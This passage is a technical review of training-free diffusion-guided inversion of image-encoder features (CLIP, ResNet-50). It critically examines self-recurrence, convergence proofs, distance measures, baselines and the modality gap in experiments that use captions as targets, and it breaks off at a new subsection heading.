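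The sign of the loss gradient is easy to confuse because it depends on whether guidance modifies the predicted noise or the score, which is the gradient of the log-density of noisy images. Bansal and colleagues start from classifier guidance, which subtracts the gradient of a log-probability from the predicted noise. A loss acts as a negative log-probability, so its gradient is added instead. The sign flips again when guidance modifies the score, because the score equals the predicted noise divided by $-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$. *Finetuning-Free Diffusion Model with Adaptive Constraint Guidance for Inorganic Crystal Structure Generation* (2026) writes universal guidance in terms of the score, so it subtracts the loss gradient.

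Shirahama and colleagues set $w$ to 4, which makes the correction about four times as long as the noise prediction. For CLIP guidance, Bansal and colleagues multiplied the raw gradient by $10\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$. Their correction shrinks as the noise falls and as the loss approaches its minimum, where the gradient vanishes. Shirahama and colleagues' rescaled correction doesn't shrink in either case, so it stays just as large when the feature is already close to the target.

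To choose the weight, Shirahama and colleagues tried 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 on 15 source images with CLIP. A weight of 8 gave smaller distances than 4, but some of the images it produced were too unrealistic to interpret. The distance at the chosen weight is therefore not the smallest the method can reach, and the realism of the images depends partly on a weight that the researchers chose by looking at them.

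The clipping threshold involves a similar compromise. For CLIP and ResNet-50, it is three standard deviations of the gradient's values. For ViT-H/14, a large vision transformer, it is two, because a threshold of three often left large black areas in the image. A few black areas remained at two, but with a still lower threshold the features no longer came close enough to the target.

### Repeated steps and their cost

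One pass through the 1,000 steps does not bring the feature close enough, and the pretrained model fixes the number of steps. Shirahama and colleagues therefore repeat each step several times, a technique that Bansal and colleagues call self-recurrence. After computing $z_{t-1}$, the program adds enough fresh Gaussian noise $\Delta$ to return to the noise level of step $t$, and then denoises again with guidance:

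$$z_t^{\text{new}} = \sqrt{1-\beta_t}\,z_{t-1} + \sqrt{\beta_t}\,\Delta$$

Substituting the sampling formula for $z_{t-1}$ and combining the two noise terms shows the effect of one round:

$$z_t^{\text{new}} = z_t - \frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon' + \sqrt{\beta_t(2-\beta_t)}\,\Delta$$

Without guidance, a round of self-recurrence is almost exactly a step of Langevin dynamics, a standard sampling method that combines small moves towards more probable points with random noise. Repeating it keeps the latent typical of real images at that noise level. Guidance adds a pull towards the target in every round. The extra rounds can therefore reduce the distance to the target further, while the denoising network can repair more of the damage from guidance.

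Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, offer a proof that repetition brings the latents back towards the distribution of real noisy images. In each round, the bound on the discrepancy shrinks by the factor

$$1 - 2Q\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}\,B}{2\sqrt{\beta_t}}\right)$$

plus a small solver error. $Q$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds its argument, and $B$ is at least twice the length of the latent. For Stable Diffusion the bound has no practical force. A latent of 16,384 numbers of typical size 1 has length 128, so $B$ is at least 256. Even with $\beta_t$ at 0.02, the argument of $Q$ is about 900 and the factor is indistinguishable from 1. The case for self-recurrence is therefore empirical. In an example from Bansal and colleagues, an image guided by a segmentation map became more coherent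 as they went from 1 to 4 to 10 rounds.

The number of rounds isn't the same throughout the run. The first steps largely settle the layout of the image, and a bad layout is hard to correct later. Shirahama and colleagues use 1,000 rounds at each of the first five steps and 8 at each of the other 995, which they call early step emphasis. In total, one image takes

$$5 \times 1{,}000 + 995 \times 8 = 12{,}960$$

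guided evaluations, compared with 8,000 if every step had 8 rounds. The extra 4,960 evaluations achieved little in their own ablation. On the 15 source images, the mean squared distance was 0.0655 with early emphasis and 0.0691 without it, a reduction of 5%. The standard deviation across images was over 0.03 in both cases. They conclude that the strategy is effective, but a difference this small, from one run per image, could easily be chance. The ablation also measured only the distance, although the reason for the strategy was the layout.

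Generating one image on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, took an average of 8,830 seconds for CLIP and 8,951 for ResNet-50, or about two and a half hours at 0.7 seconds per evaluation. ViT-H/14 took 16,897 seconds on the same card. The researchers ran each of the 15 source images three times per encoder, and give the computation time as a reason for using so few images. The 45 CLIP runs alone add up to 4.6 days on one card. Training a FeatInv decoder takes about as many GPU-days, but the decoder can then generate images for any number of targets, so guidance takes less computation only for a small number of images.

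### What exact conditioning would require

Random starting noise makes the runs differ, so it is tempting to treat their outputs as samples from the preimage set, and the differences between them as a measure of what the feature leaves open. A sampler that justified this would have to draw each matching image in proportion to how common it is under the generator prior $p(x_0)$. With a soft tolerance, its target distribution would be

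$$p(x_0 \mid \varphi_0) \propto p(x_0)\,e^{-\lambda\,\ell(x_0)}, \qquad \ell(x_0) = \|f(x_0)-\varphi_0\|^2$$

where a larger $\lambda$ means a stricter match. (The derivation is the same for latents, with the expanding network counted as part of $f$.) A diffusion sampler needs the noisy version of this distribution at each step. Averaging over all clean images that could lie behind $x_t$ gives

$$p_t(x_t \mid \varphi_0) \propto \int p(x_t \mid x_0)\,p(x_0)\,e^{-\lambda\,\ell(x_0)}\,dx_0$$

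By Bayes' rule, $p(x_t \mid x_0)\,p(x_0) = p_t(x_t)\,p(x_0 \mid x_t)$, and $p_t(x_t)$ can move outside the integral. The logarithm then splits into two terms, with gradient

$$\nabla \log p_t(x_t \mid \varphi_0) = \nabla \log p_t(x_t) + \nabla \log \mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{-\lambda\,\ell(x_0)} \mid x_t\right]$$

The denoising network provides the first term. The second term, the exact guidance, requires an expectation over clean images. Estimating it directly for a single step would mean fully denoising the image in many different ways, encoding each result and averaging $e^{-\lambda\ell}$.

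Training-free guidance puts the expectation inside the loss instead. It averages the clean images first, which yields the estimate $\hat{x}_0$, and computes the loss of the average:

$$\nabla \log \mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{-\lambda\,\ell(x_0)} \mid x_t\right] \;\longrightarrow\; -\lambda\,\nabla\,\ell\big(\mathbb{E}[x_0 \mid x_t]\big)$$

The four-pixel encoder shows how much the approximation can differ from the exact expectation. Suppose the target is (1, 0) and a noisy image is equally likely to have come from an all-black image, with feature (0, 0), or from one with a white top row, with feature (2, 0). Both are at distance 1 from the target, so the exact expectation is $e^{-\lambda}$, which is close to zero for a strict match. The average of the two images has a grey top row and its feature is exactly (1, 0), so the approximate loss and its gradient are both zero. The guidance therefore does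 nothing, even though neither possible image has the target feature. Later steps can still correct this once the estimate moves towards one of the two images, but by then part of the layout is already fixed.

Averaging over random variations of $\hat{x}_0$ does not solve the problem either. One existing method draws these variations from a Gaussian centred on $\hat{x}_0$. Shen and colleagues point out that image space has so many dimensions that nearly all such draws lie in a thin shell around the centre, and this shell may contain none of the real images that could have produced $x_t$.

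They conclude that training-free guidance is better understood as optimisation, in which each step moves the latent to reduce the loss. This affects how to interpret the spread of the outputs. Suppose the generator produces the four-pixel image with its white pixel at the top left nine times as often as the one with the white pixel at the top right. An exact sampler for the feature (1, 0) would return them in a ratio of nine to one. An optimiser returns whichever match it reaches from its random start, so the ratio could be anything, including ten to zero. The spread then depends on the step size, the number of rounds and the shape of the loss, as well as on the feature.

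The fresh noise that self-recurrence adds in every round does not turn the optimiser back into a sampler. Even under ideal conditions, the rounds would sample with the approximate loss instead of the exact one. They would also need the true gradient, but rescaling and clipping change its length and direction.

Shirahama and colleagues also select their outputs in a way that suits optimisation, keeping the image with the smallest distance reached during the run, which they call the best image. The distance usually rises again before the run ends, so the best image is an estimate from the middle of the run and has less detail than the final image. They observe that the best images from three runs vary relatively little and resemble the source. This shows that the method is fairly repeatable, but it is weak evidence about how varied the matching images are. If an attribute were split evenly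 between two values among those images, even three perfect samples would all agree on it a quarter of the time.

### When the loss is sure to fall

Shen and colleagues prove that guidance reduces the loss under certain conditions. Write $\ell_t(x_t)$ for the loss of the clean image estimated from $x_t$. The result assumes the following:

- The loss is Lipschitz in the clean image with constant $L$, so that moving the image by a distance $d$ changes the loss by at most $Ld$.
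- The score is Lipschitz in the noisy image with constant $S$.
- The loss satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition $\|\nabla\ell\|^2 \ge \mu\,\ell$ for some $\mu > 0$, so the gradient can vanish only where the loss is zero.

Let $v$ be the smallest variance, in any direction, of the clean images that could lie behind $x_t$, scaled by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ as in the mixing formula. After one gradient step of size $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}/(L(1+S))$ from $x_t$ to $\hat{x}_t$,

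$$\ell_t(\hat{x}_t) \le (1-\kappa)\,\ell_t(x_t), \qquad \kappa = \frac{\mu\,v^2}{L(1+S)\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,(1-\bar\alpha_t)^2}$$

The denoising that follows may raise the loss again. If it multiplies the loss by at most $1/(1-\kappa')$, with $\kappa' < \kappa$, then each full step multiplies the loss by at most $(1-\kappa)/(1-\kappa')$. For example, with $\kappa = 0.01$ and $\kappa' = 0.005$, 1,000 steps would reduce the loss to less than 1% of its starting value.

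A real encoder can easily violate the PL condition, which rules out any image whose feature hasn't reached the target but where no small change reduces the distance. Shen and colleagues cite evidence that neural networks satisfy such conditions locally, but this helps only if the search starts in the right region. The condition also assumes that some image has the target feature. That is plausible when the target comes from a photograph, though the generator must still be able to produce a match. It is doubtful when the target is the CLIP feature of a caption, and when Shirahama and colleagues used captions as targets, their decoder ended far from those targets.

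The proof assumes only that the loss is Lipschitz, which is too weak, because the theorem it relies on requires the gradient of the loss to be Lipschitz. For example, the loss $|x|$ satisfies the stated assumptions between −1 and 1 with $L = \mu = 1$, but a gradient step of size 1 from $x = 0.1$ lands at −0.9, where the loss is nine times as large. ResNet-50 does not meet the stronger requirement, because it sets negative internal values to zero and its gradient jumps wherever a value crosses zero. The pixel rounding in Shirahama and colleagues' decoder also violates this requirement.

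The variance $v$ depends on the generator, and it is probably tiny. Real images occupy a small part of the space of all pixel combinations, so there are many directions in which the plausible clean images hardly differ, and then $\kappa$ is close to zero. The proof also shows how the generator shapes the search, through the relation

$$\nabla_{x_t}\,\ell \;\propto\; \mathrm{Cov}[x_0 \mid x_t]\;\nabla_{\hat{x}_0}\,\ell$$

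The covariance matrix describes how the plausible clean images vary, so guidance can change an image only in ways that those images still vary. If a generator only produces four-pixel images with a black right column, the covariance for the two pixels in that column is zero, and no guidance weight will make them white.

The guided decoder also departs from the algorithm in the proposition. Its correction has a fixed relative length, whereas the proof relies on steps that shrink with the gradient. The proposition also assumes that denoising never undoes more than guidance has gained. Shen and colleagues expect this assumption to fail early in the run and hold later. In their example, which guides a diffusion model with ResNet-50 towards the class "indigo bird", the loss oscillates at first and then drops quickly. The late rise in distance that Shirahama and colleagues report shows that the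 assumption can fail near the end too. A low loss also doesn't mean that the image looks right. Shen and colleagues show a run that reached a low loss but still failed, which they attribute to adversarial gradients.

Guidance can be viewed as optimisation, and better optimisation improves its results. Shen and colleagues adapted the step size to the gradient and averaged the gradient over randomly altered copies of the estimated image. On portraits guided by a segmentation map, the mean distance to the target was 1,576, compared with 2,247 for universal guidance and 1,657 for the older method they had modified. The older method also failed to turn faces to the left within 50 steps when the generator mostly produced faces turned to the right. The adaptive step size alone fixed this. A pose may therefore be missing from a guided decoder's outputs only because the search stopped too early.

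### Other decoders that need no training

A search can also work without a generator. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) inverts features by adjusting the pixels of a grey image over 500 iterations, and notes that this produces uninterpretable images for ordinary encoders. *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024) replaces the generator with random alterations. It shifts the image, recolours it or adds noise before each evaluation, so that only content that survives these changes can match the target feature.

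*Implicit Inversion Turns CLIP into a Decoder* (D'Orazio, Briglia et al., 2026) represents the image as a small network that takes a pixel position and outputs its colour. The search changes the network's weights, starting with the layers that control coarse structure and then moving to those that control fine detail. Each of the 400 steps averages CLIP's features over 32 altered copies of the image, for a total of 12,800 encoder evaluations. That is nearly as many as in the guided decoder, yet a text-to-image run takes only 23 to 29 seconds on a workstation card. The hardware and CLIP versions differ, but the short run time suggests that the guided decoder spends most of its time on the diffusion model.

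Their reconstructions of photographs are weak evidence about what CLIP encodes, because the search starts from a blurred copy of the source image, which already contains its colours and layout. In their tests with text prompts, starting from an image that did not fit the prompt still produced the right subject, but the starting image influenced the arrangement of objects and, more strongly, the colours.

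They also found the same conflict between match and realism that Shirahama and colleagues did. Their full method scored 38.8 for CLIP similarity to the caption, with an FID of 107.1 (lower is more realistic). Without the training that makes the starting network robust to changes in its weights, similarity rose to 43.0 and FID worsened to 121.0. Without the coarse-to-fine schedule and a loss term that keeps the feature near those of real photographs, similarity was 49.5 and FID was 119.7.

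Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Visual Secrets*, keep the diffusion model but search over its starting noise $v$. They wanted to know whether an attacker could recover private photographs from features that a phone sends to a server. With $G$ as the whole generation process, the search minimizes

$$\|f(G(v)) - \varphi_0\|^2 + \mathrm{TV}(G(v))$$

where TV penalizes abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. Each of the 1,500 iterations generates a complete image in 20 denoising steps, which adds up to 30,000 passes through the denoising network. In return, the loss applies to a finished image and not to a blurry average, so the approximation in guided sampling does not arise. The method is still an optimiser, and its outputs are not samples from the preimage set.

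Zhang and colleagues used a latent diffusion model with an architecture similar to Stable Diffusion's, trained on licensed images. They compared the search over starting noise with one over pixels and one over the latent that the model's expanding network receives, without the denoising process. The table gives the structural similarity between reconstruction and source, which is 1 for identical images, averaged over 100 photographs:

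| Feature | Search over pixels | Search over the latent | Search over the starting noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, layer 12 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| ResNet-50, layer 24 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| ResNet-50, layer 36 | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| CLIP, final output | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

At layer 36, two searches on the same features give very different results, one recovering almost nothing and the other a close likeness, so a poor reconstruction does not show that the information is missing. At layer 48, the search over starting noise also failed, with a similarity of 0.03. A text prompt describing the background, such as "blue sky" or "snow", raised the similarity to 0.54. The prompt may have led the search to a better region, or it may only have supplied the background. Zhang and colleagues do not report any comparison of features, so their results do not show whether the failed runs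 missed the target features or matched them with a different image.

The search method also affects how much the outputs vary. D'Orazio and colleagues generated several images for one prompt with their own method and with Direct Ascent Synthesis, which adjusts pixels at several resolutions at once. The images matched the prompt about equally well, with CLIP similarities of 0.315 for their method and 0.303 for Direct Ascent Synthesis, but the pixel variance between runs was about seven times higher with their method (0.0447 compared with 0.0060).

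## What counts as a feature match, and what has been guaranteed

The first premise of the argument is that the generated image has a feature close to the target. Anyone can check this by running the encoder on the image and comparing the result with the target. But researchers compare the two in at least four ways, and an image can pass one test while failing another.

### Four measures of closeness

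Let $\varphi$ be the feature of the generated image and $\varphi_0$ the target. Squared distance adds up the squared differences between their numbers. Cosine similarity, $c$, compares only their directions and ignores their lengths. The two are related by

$$\|\varphi-\varphi_0\|^2 = \|\varphi\|^2 + \|\varphi_0\|^2 - 2\,c\,\|\varphi\|\,\|\varphi_0\|$$

Neighbour rank is the source photograph's position when a collection is sorted by distance from the generated image. Class agreement means that a classifier assigns the same class to both features.

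Suppose features have only two numbers, and the classifier answers "cat" if the first is larger and "dog" if the second is. The target comes from a photograph of a cat and is (4, 3). The collection contains this photograph and one of a dog, with feature (3, 4). Three generated images could score as follows:

| Feature of the generated image | Squared distance | Cosine similarity | Rank of the source | Same class? |
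|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 6) | 25 | 1.00 | 1 | Yes |
| (3.4, 3.6) | 0.72 | 0.99 | 2 | No |
| (9, 0) | 34 | 0.80 | 1 | Yes |

The first feature points in the same direction as the target but is twice as long. The second is closer to the target than the dog photograph is (0.72 against 2), but it lies on the dog's side of the class boundary. The third is far from the target in both distance and direction, but it passes the rank and class tests because the dog photograph is even further from it.

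A small enough distance ensures a good result on the other three measures, but good results on those measures don't ensure a small distance. In the example, the class boundary is 0.71 from the target, so every feature within a squared distance of 0.5 keeps the class "cat". For a target of length $r$ and a residual of length $\delta < r$, the cosine similarity is at least $\sqrt{1-\delta^2/r^2}$. The source must rank first if the residual is less than half the distance from the target to the nearest other photograph. Distance is therefore the best test of the first premise, provided there is a suitable scale to judge it by.

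Neukirch and colleagues instead call the classifier's output the most reliable measure, because some directions in feature space matter little to the classifier. This makes sense for studying the classifier's decisions, but two features can give the same class and differ in almost everything else. The measures disagreed in the paper's own results, where ConvNeXt's reconstructions had a higher cosine similarity than SwinV2's but kept the top class less often.

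### Distances for 200 photographs

The largest test of the guided decoder is in the 2026 revision of the paper by Shirahama and colleagues. They took 100 source photographs from ImageNet and 100 from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with captions. The encoders were the ResNet-50 version of CLIP's image encoder and an ordinary ResNet-50. For comparison, they searched the full collections for the photograph with the feature nearest to each target. For ResNet-50, they also generated images with an RCDM decoder trained on its features. The table gives the mean squared distance to the target, with the standard deviation across images:

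| Image | CLIP | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Guided decoder, best image of the run | 0.076 ± 0.033 | 8.6 ± 3.2 |
| Guided decoder, final image | 0.253 ± 0.135 | 24.4 ± 12.3 |
| Nearest photograph, MS-COCO sources | 1.297 ± 0.539 | 70.7 ± 53.5 (both collections) |
| Nearest photograph, ImageNet sources | 1.239 ± 0.552 | |
| RCDM | not applicable | 277 ± 95 |

The two columns have different units because each encoder has its own scale. The best images have a mean squared distance that is 6% of the nearest photograph's for CLIP and 12% for ResNet-50. Squaring makes the matches look closer than they are. In unsquared distance, the figures are about 25% and 35%.

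With CLIP, all 200 generated images were closer to the target than the nearest photograph, but with ResNet-50, five were not. All five had ImageNet sources, and the nearest photograph was always from the same class as the source. Shirahama and colleagues point out that ResNet-50 learned to put such photographs in one class, so their features tend to be very similar.

They also ran the CLIP experiment again. The mean was 0.057 for MS-COCO sources and 0.092 for ImageNet sources, or about 0.075 overall, so the average result is repeatable. The spacing of the photographs doesn't explain the gap between the two collections, because the nearest photographs were about equally far away in both.

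When the target comes from a photograph, that photograph is an exact match, so any residual must come from the search or the generator. Some of it may be unavoidable, because Stable Diffusion's autoencoder can't reproduce every photograph perfectly. One could estimate roughly how much by passing the source photographs through the autoencoder and measuring how far their features move. Shirahama and colleagues do not report this check.

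The squared distance from the target to RCDM's images was on average almost four times the squared distance to the nearest photograph. When Shirahama and colleagues separated the ImageNet and MS-COCO photographs, the guided decoder's images were considerably closer to the target than RCDM's in both collections. The separate results matter because RCDM had trained on ImageNet, which might have put it at a disadvantage on MS-COCO.

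### How a distant image can have a perfect rank

Bordes and colleagues interpret a rank of 1 as a match. RCDM's near-perfect ranks seem to conflict with a mean squared distance of 277, partly because the ranks were measured on self-supervised encoders and the distance on a supervised ResNet-50. The reference sets also differed, since Shirahama and colleagues searched the full collections, not only ImageNet's validation photographs.

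But even with the same encoder and the same photographs, an image can have a perfect rank and a large residual. Let $e$ be the vector from the target to the generated image's feature, and $d$ the vector from the target to another photograph's feature. The source ranks ahead of that photograph if $\|e\|^2 < \|e-d\|^2$, which simplifies to

$$e \cdot d < \tfrac{1}{2}\|d\|^2$$

The condition limits only the part of the residual that points towards the other photograph. In the ResNet-50 experiment, typical lengths are 16.6 for $e$ (the square root of 277) and 8.4 for $d$ (the square root of 70.7). With these lengths, the source ranks ahead whenever the angle between the two vectors is more than about 75 degrees. In a space of 2,048 dimensions, two random directions are nearly always within 4 degrees of a right angle. So if RCDM's errors are unrelated to where other photographs lie, the source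 will rank first, even though the generated image is twice as far from the target as the target's nearest neighbour is.

### The choice of baseline

In a larger collection, the nearest photograph would usually be closer, so the same generated images would look worse by comparison. For ViT-H/14, Shirahama and colleagues use two other baselines. Their 15 source photographs have a mean squared distance of 2,914 from one another, while ten photographs of tuskers that they picked for looking alike have a mean of 716. A given residual is therefore about four times smaller relative to the first baseline than to the second.

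With CLIP, the nearest photograph in feature space may not be the most similar one. Mistretta, Baldrati and colleagues (2025) note in *Cross the Gap* that CLIP's training compares images only with captions, so distances between images may be unreliable. To test this, they searched for an input to the text encoder that produced a feature similar to the query photograph's, then used that feature in place of the original. For CLIP's ViT-B/32, this raised the average score for retrieving similar photographs from 39.2 to 41.2 out of 100 over 15 datasets. The improvement is small, but the new features contained no information that the original ones lacked.

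A more useful baseline for studying an attribute is the distance the feature moves when only that attribute changes. Suppose removing a dog's collar moves the CLIP feature by 0.2. The guided decoder's typical residual is 0.28 (the square root of 0.076), so an image without the collar could easily count as a match, even though the feature does respond to the collar. Bordes and colleagues' comparison with flipped and recoloured copies of the source is a partial baseline of this kind.

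### Best images, final images and saved files

The main result for the guided decoder uses the best image from each run. The mean squared distance for the final images is 3.3 times as large as for the best images with CLIP, and 2.8 times as large with ResNet-50. Shirahama and colleagues suspect that the constant guidance weight causes the difference.

Reporting the best image is legitimate as long as viewers interpret that same image, because its feature is as close to the target as reported. However, it is selected from thousands of intermediate images, whereas the RCDM figures involve no such selection. Comparing final images is fairer, and the guided decoder's are still much closer to the target (24.4 against 277). They are also closer on average than the nearest photograph, but by a smaller margin than the best images. In plain distance, they are about 45% as far from the target as the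 nearest photograph for CLIP and 59% for ResNet-50. With ResNet-50, at least five final images must be further away than the nearest photograph, because a final image can never be closer than the best image of its run.

The imperfect simulation of saving also matters. The shift of about 0.011 in CLIP's feature sounds negligible, but it is a squared distance. In plain distance it is 0.105, more than a third of the typical residual. If the published distances are for simulated images, the triangle inequality limits the residual $\delta$ of the saved file:

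$$0.276 - 0.105 \le \delta \le 0.276 + 0.105$$

The squared distance after saving is therefore between 0.029 and 0.145. Even the upper limit, which is nearly double the value before saving, is only about a ninth of the squared distance to the nearest photograph. The same limits apply to the mean over all images if saving shifts each one by 0.105. The CLIP result therefore holds, though measuring the distance after reloading the file would avoid the problem. For ResNet-50, there is no published figure for the effect of saving.

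### Three meanings of "guarantee"

In the 2025 abstract, Shirahama and colleagues described features "guaranteed to closely match" the target. "Guaranteed" could refer to a theorem, an objective or a measurement. The 2026 revision dropped the word from the abstract.

No theorem guarantees in advance that this decoder's output will be within a certain distance of the target. The proof by Shen and colleagues comes closest, but ResNet-50 does not meet its conditions. No theorem could cover every possible target. ResNet-50 averages values already cut off at zero, so none of the 2,048 numbers in its feature can be negative. If a target has −1 in one position, every image's feature is at a squared distance of at least 1 from it. A theorem would have to be limited to targets that are features of images the generator can produce.

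An objective is a loss that rewards a close match. The guided decoder has one, and Shirahama and colleagues describe it as enforcing the match. RCDM's loss has no such term, although Bordes and colleagues also say their method ensures faithful features. An objective determines which quantity the search reduces, but not how small that quantity becomes. The distance rises late in the run, so the match can get worse even while guidance is active.

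If a finished image's feature is measured to be 0.3 from the target, the image belongs to the preimage set for every tolerance of 0.3 or more, no matter how it was produced. A researcher can choose a tolerance in advance and discard any image whose feature is farther from the target. This works for trained decoders too, but the researcher may have to discard many more images. In the ResNet-50 experiment, for example, the mean squared distance to the nearest photograph was 70.7, more than two standard deviations below RCDM's mean, so few of RCDM's images would pass if that were the limit.

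The evidence supports a guarantee only in this last sense. The success rate is also good when the targets are photographs. With CLIP, 200 successes out of 200 imply, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 1.5% of similar targets would fail to beat the nearest photograph. With ResNet-50, 5 of the 100 ImageNet targets failed. These rates do not apply to other kinds of targets.

### Captions as targets

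CLIP maps captions into the same space as images, so a caption's feature can also serve as a target. Shirahama and colleagues tried this with one caption for each of their 100 MS-COCO photographs. The generated images looked nothing like the photographs, and their mean squared distance to the target was 66.3 (range 32.8 to 134.3).

Much of this distance is due to the difference in length between caption and photograph features. Caption features have a mean length of 10.1, compared with 2.08 for photograph features. CLIP's training uses only cosine similarity, so it never required the lengths to match. Shirahama and colleagues therefore shortened each caption feature to 2.08 and repeated the experiment. The mean squared distance fell to 2.48, still over 30 times the distance for photographic targets. Some objects from the captions were now barely recognisable in the images.

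The directions also differ greatly, and rescaling had little effect on them:

| Image compared with a caption | Mean cosine similarity | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph paired with a different caption | 0.10 | 84° |
| Photograph paired with this caption | 0.25 | 75° |
| Generated image, original caption feature | 0.60 | 53° |
| Generated image, rescaled caption feature | 0.65 | 49° |

Even a photograph and its own caption are far apart, because images and captions occupy different regions, a separation called the modality gap. *Unconstrained Open Vocabulary Image Classification* (2024) gives similar figures for several CLIP models. Matching pairs are 70 to 85 degrees apart, and unrelated pairs are only 8 to 12 degrees further apart.

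CLIP can work with such a gap because its loss depends only on the differences between similarities. If the cosine similarity of every pair rose by the same amount, the loss would stay the same. Training also divides the similarities by a temperature (0.01, according to Mistretta and colleagues) and then exponentiates them. The difference of 0.15 between matching and unrelated pairs thus becomes a factor of $e^{15}$, about three million, in favour of the right caption.

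Researchers disagree about the cause of the gap. One explanation, described in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026), is that the encoders already map images and captions to separate narrow cones before training, and training does not bring them together. The paper contrasts this with experiments suggesting that neither the starting weights nor differences between the two kinds of data are responsible. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) adds that studies measure different things under the same name. Some measure the distance between the average image feature and the average caption feature, while others measure how easily the two groups can be told apart.

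### What a failed match shows

Shirahama and colleagues conclude that no real images have features near those of the captions. Their decoder failed to produce reasonable images from caption features, and they argue that it would have succeeded if real images existed near the target. As a control, they used photograph features multiplied by 0.8 or 1.2 as targets. The decoder matched these with a cosine similarity above 0.99, and the images looked reasonable.

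However, the control targets were still close to real photographs. Multiplying a feature of length 2.08 by 1.2 moves it by a squared distance of only 0.17, far less than the 1.3 to the nearest other photograph. Based on the published averages, a rescaled caption feature is at a squared distance of about 6.5 from its own photograph. The control therefore shows that the decoder can handle an unusual length, but not that it would find matching images, if any exist, in a distant part of the feature space.

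The same calculation reveals a weakness of the nearest-photograph baseline. The generated images, at 2.48, are much closer to the rescaled captions than the described photographs are. Before rescaling, the figures are 66 for the generated images and about 96 for the photographs. Shirahama and colleagues do not report the distance from each caption to its nearest photograph, but if even that photograph is far away, the generated images would be closer and count as matches. They are obviously poor matches only on an absolute scale, where the mean squared distance is 57% of the target's squared length for rescaled captions, compared with less than 2% when the targets are photographs.

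To see what went wrong, it helps to separate length from direction. For a target of length $r$ and a cosine similarity of $c$, the smallest possible squared distance is

$$r^2(1-c^2)$$

and an image reaches it when its feature has length $rc$. With $r = 2.08$ and $c = 0.65$, this gives about 2.5, almost exactly the distance measured. The search therefore found nearly the best length, and the remaining distance is due to direction.

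The search at least partly explains the poor match in direction. Rescaling a caption's vector does not change its direction, but it raised the mean cosine similarity of the images from 0.60 to 0.65, so the first set of runs cannot have reached the limit of what the generator can produce. A loss that used cosine similarity directly might raise it further.

Searches without an image generator show that a vision encoder can produce features close to a caption. Mistretta and colleagues bypassed the pixels of a vision transformer and optimised the patch vectors that enter its attention layers. Dell'Erba and Bagdanov (2025), in *Training-Free Diffusion Priors for Text-to-Image Generation via Optimization-based Visual Inversion*, applied the method to ViT-bigG-14, a large version of CLIP. The cosine similarity with the caption after 1,000 steps depended on the number of vectors that the search could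 adjust:

| Adjustable vectors | Cosine similarity with the caption |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.84 |
| 6 | 0.93 |
| 9 | 0.96 |

With a single vector, the search stalled at about the same similarity as the guided decoder. It found encoder outputs near captions once it had more freedom, so the single-vector result did not show that none exist. The guided decoder may be limited in a similar way, because it can return only images that Stable Diffusion can generate.

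But the optimised vectors do not come from images, and the encoder differs from the one in the caption experiment. A patch of 14 × 14 colour pixels has 588 values, whereas each patch vector in ViT-bigG-14 has 1,664, so most such vectors do not correspond to any patch. Mistretta and colleagues observe that as the similarity approaches 1, the features leave the region where image features normally lie. To try to prevent this, Dell'Erba and Bagdanov penalised features for straying from the typical range of MS-COCO image features, and the similarity fell from over 0.9 to about 0.80. These results suggest that a close match to a caption requires inputs unlike ordinary photographs, which supports the conclusion of Shirahama and colleagues.

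Searches over pixels support the same conclusion. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* reports that optimising an image towards a caption with ordinary CLIP models produces mainly noise. It also reports that captions gave less realistic images than photographs did when used as targets, and suggests that the modality gap may be the cause. *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (2023) deliberately exploits this gap. Because the gap limits how closely natural images can match their captions, a search that starts from a random image can look for one that CLIP matches with many different captions at once.

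How far the conclusion holds depends on what "real images" means. The evidence is strong for existing photographs and does not depend on the decoder. Among the 100 matching pairs, the highest cosine similarity was 0.33, while an image would need at least 0.65 to come within 2.48 of a rescaled caption. The evidence is weaker for realistic images that nobody has taken, because the search and the generator could both have missed one that comes closer. RCDM's failure on segmentation masks turned out to come from the decoder, which is a reason for caution here. The experiment shows very little about arbitrary arrangements of pixels.

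Three further tests could separate these explanations: searching all of MS-COCO for the photograph nearest to each caption, starting the guided search from the caption's own photograph, and running the decoder on a CLIP model without a modality gap. Mistretta and colleagues closed the gap by fine-tuning CLIP at a temperature of 1. If the decoder matched captions as closely as photographs on their model, the gap would be the likely cause of the original failure. This test would not completely isolate the gap's effect, because the fine-tuned model was also worse at finding similar photographs, averaging 27.0, compared with 39.3 for a model fine-tuned at the usual temperature.

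The caption experiment also shows why measuring the distance matters. Developers of text-to-image systems know about the gap, and *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022) uses a separate network, called a prior, to turn a caption feature into an image feature before decoding it. But trained decoders often produce sensible pictures without this step. Dell'Erba and Bagdanov fed caption features directly into the decoder of Kandinsky 2.2, a text-to-image system. The resulting images scored 0.457 on a benchmark of how well images fit their prompts, compared with 0.410 with a trained prior, but they looked less realistic. A picture can therefore fit a caption well even when the decoder's input is unlike the feature of any photograph, and looking at the picture is not enough to tell when this has happened.

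## Images that match the feature but look wrong

An image can have almost exactly the target feature and still look like static, or like a wolf with its legs in the wrong place. The argument's second premise rules out such images because it requires the encoder's response to the image to be informative. Encoders learn from photographs, so their response to an image very unlike a photograph may reveal little about how they respond to real ones.

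An image that differs from the source image but has nearly the same feature is called a metamer. The term comes from research on human vision, where two physically different lights can look the same colour because the eye responds to them in the same way. Metamers can look normal. For example, two photographs of a dog in different poses could be metamers for a classifier, which would be sensible. An adversarial match, by contrast, is a feature match reached through image changes that mean nothing to a human viewer, such as a faint pattern of noise.

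### How a tiny residual can hide a large difference

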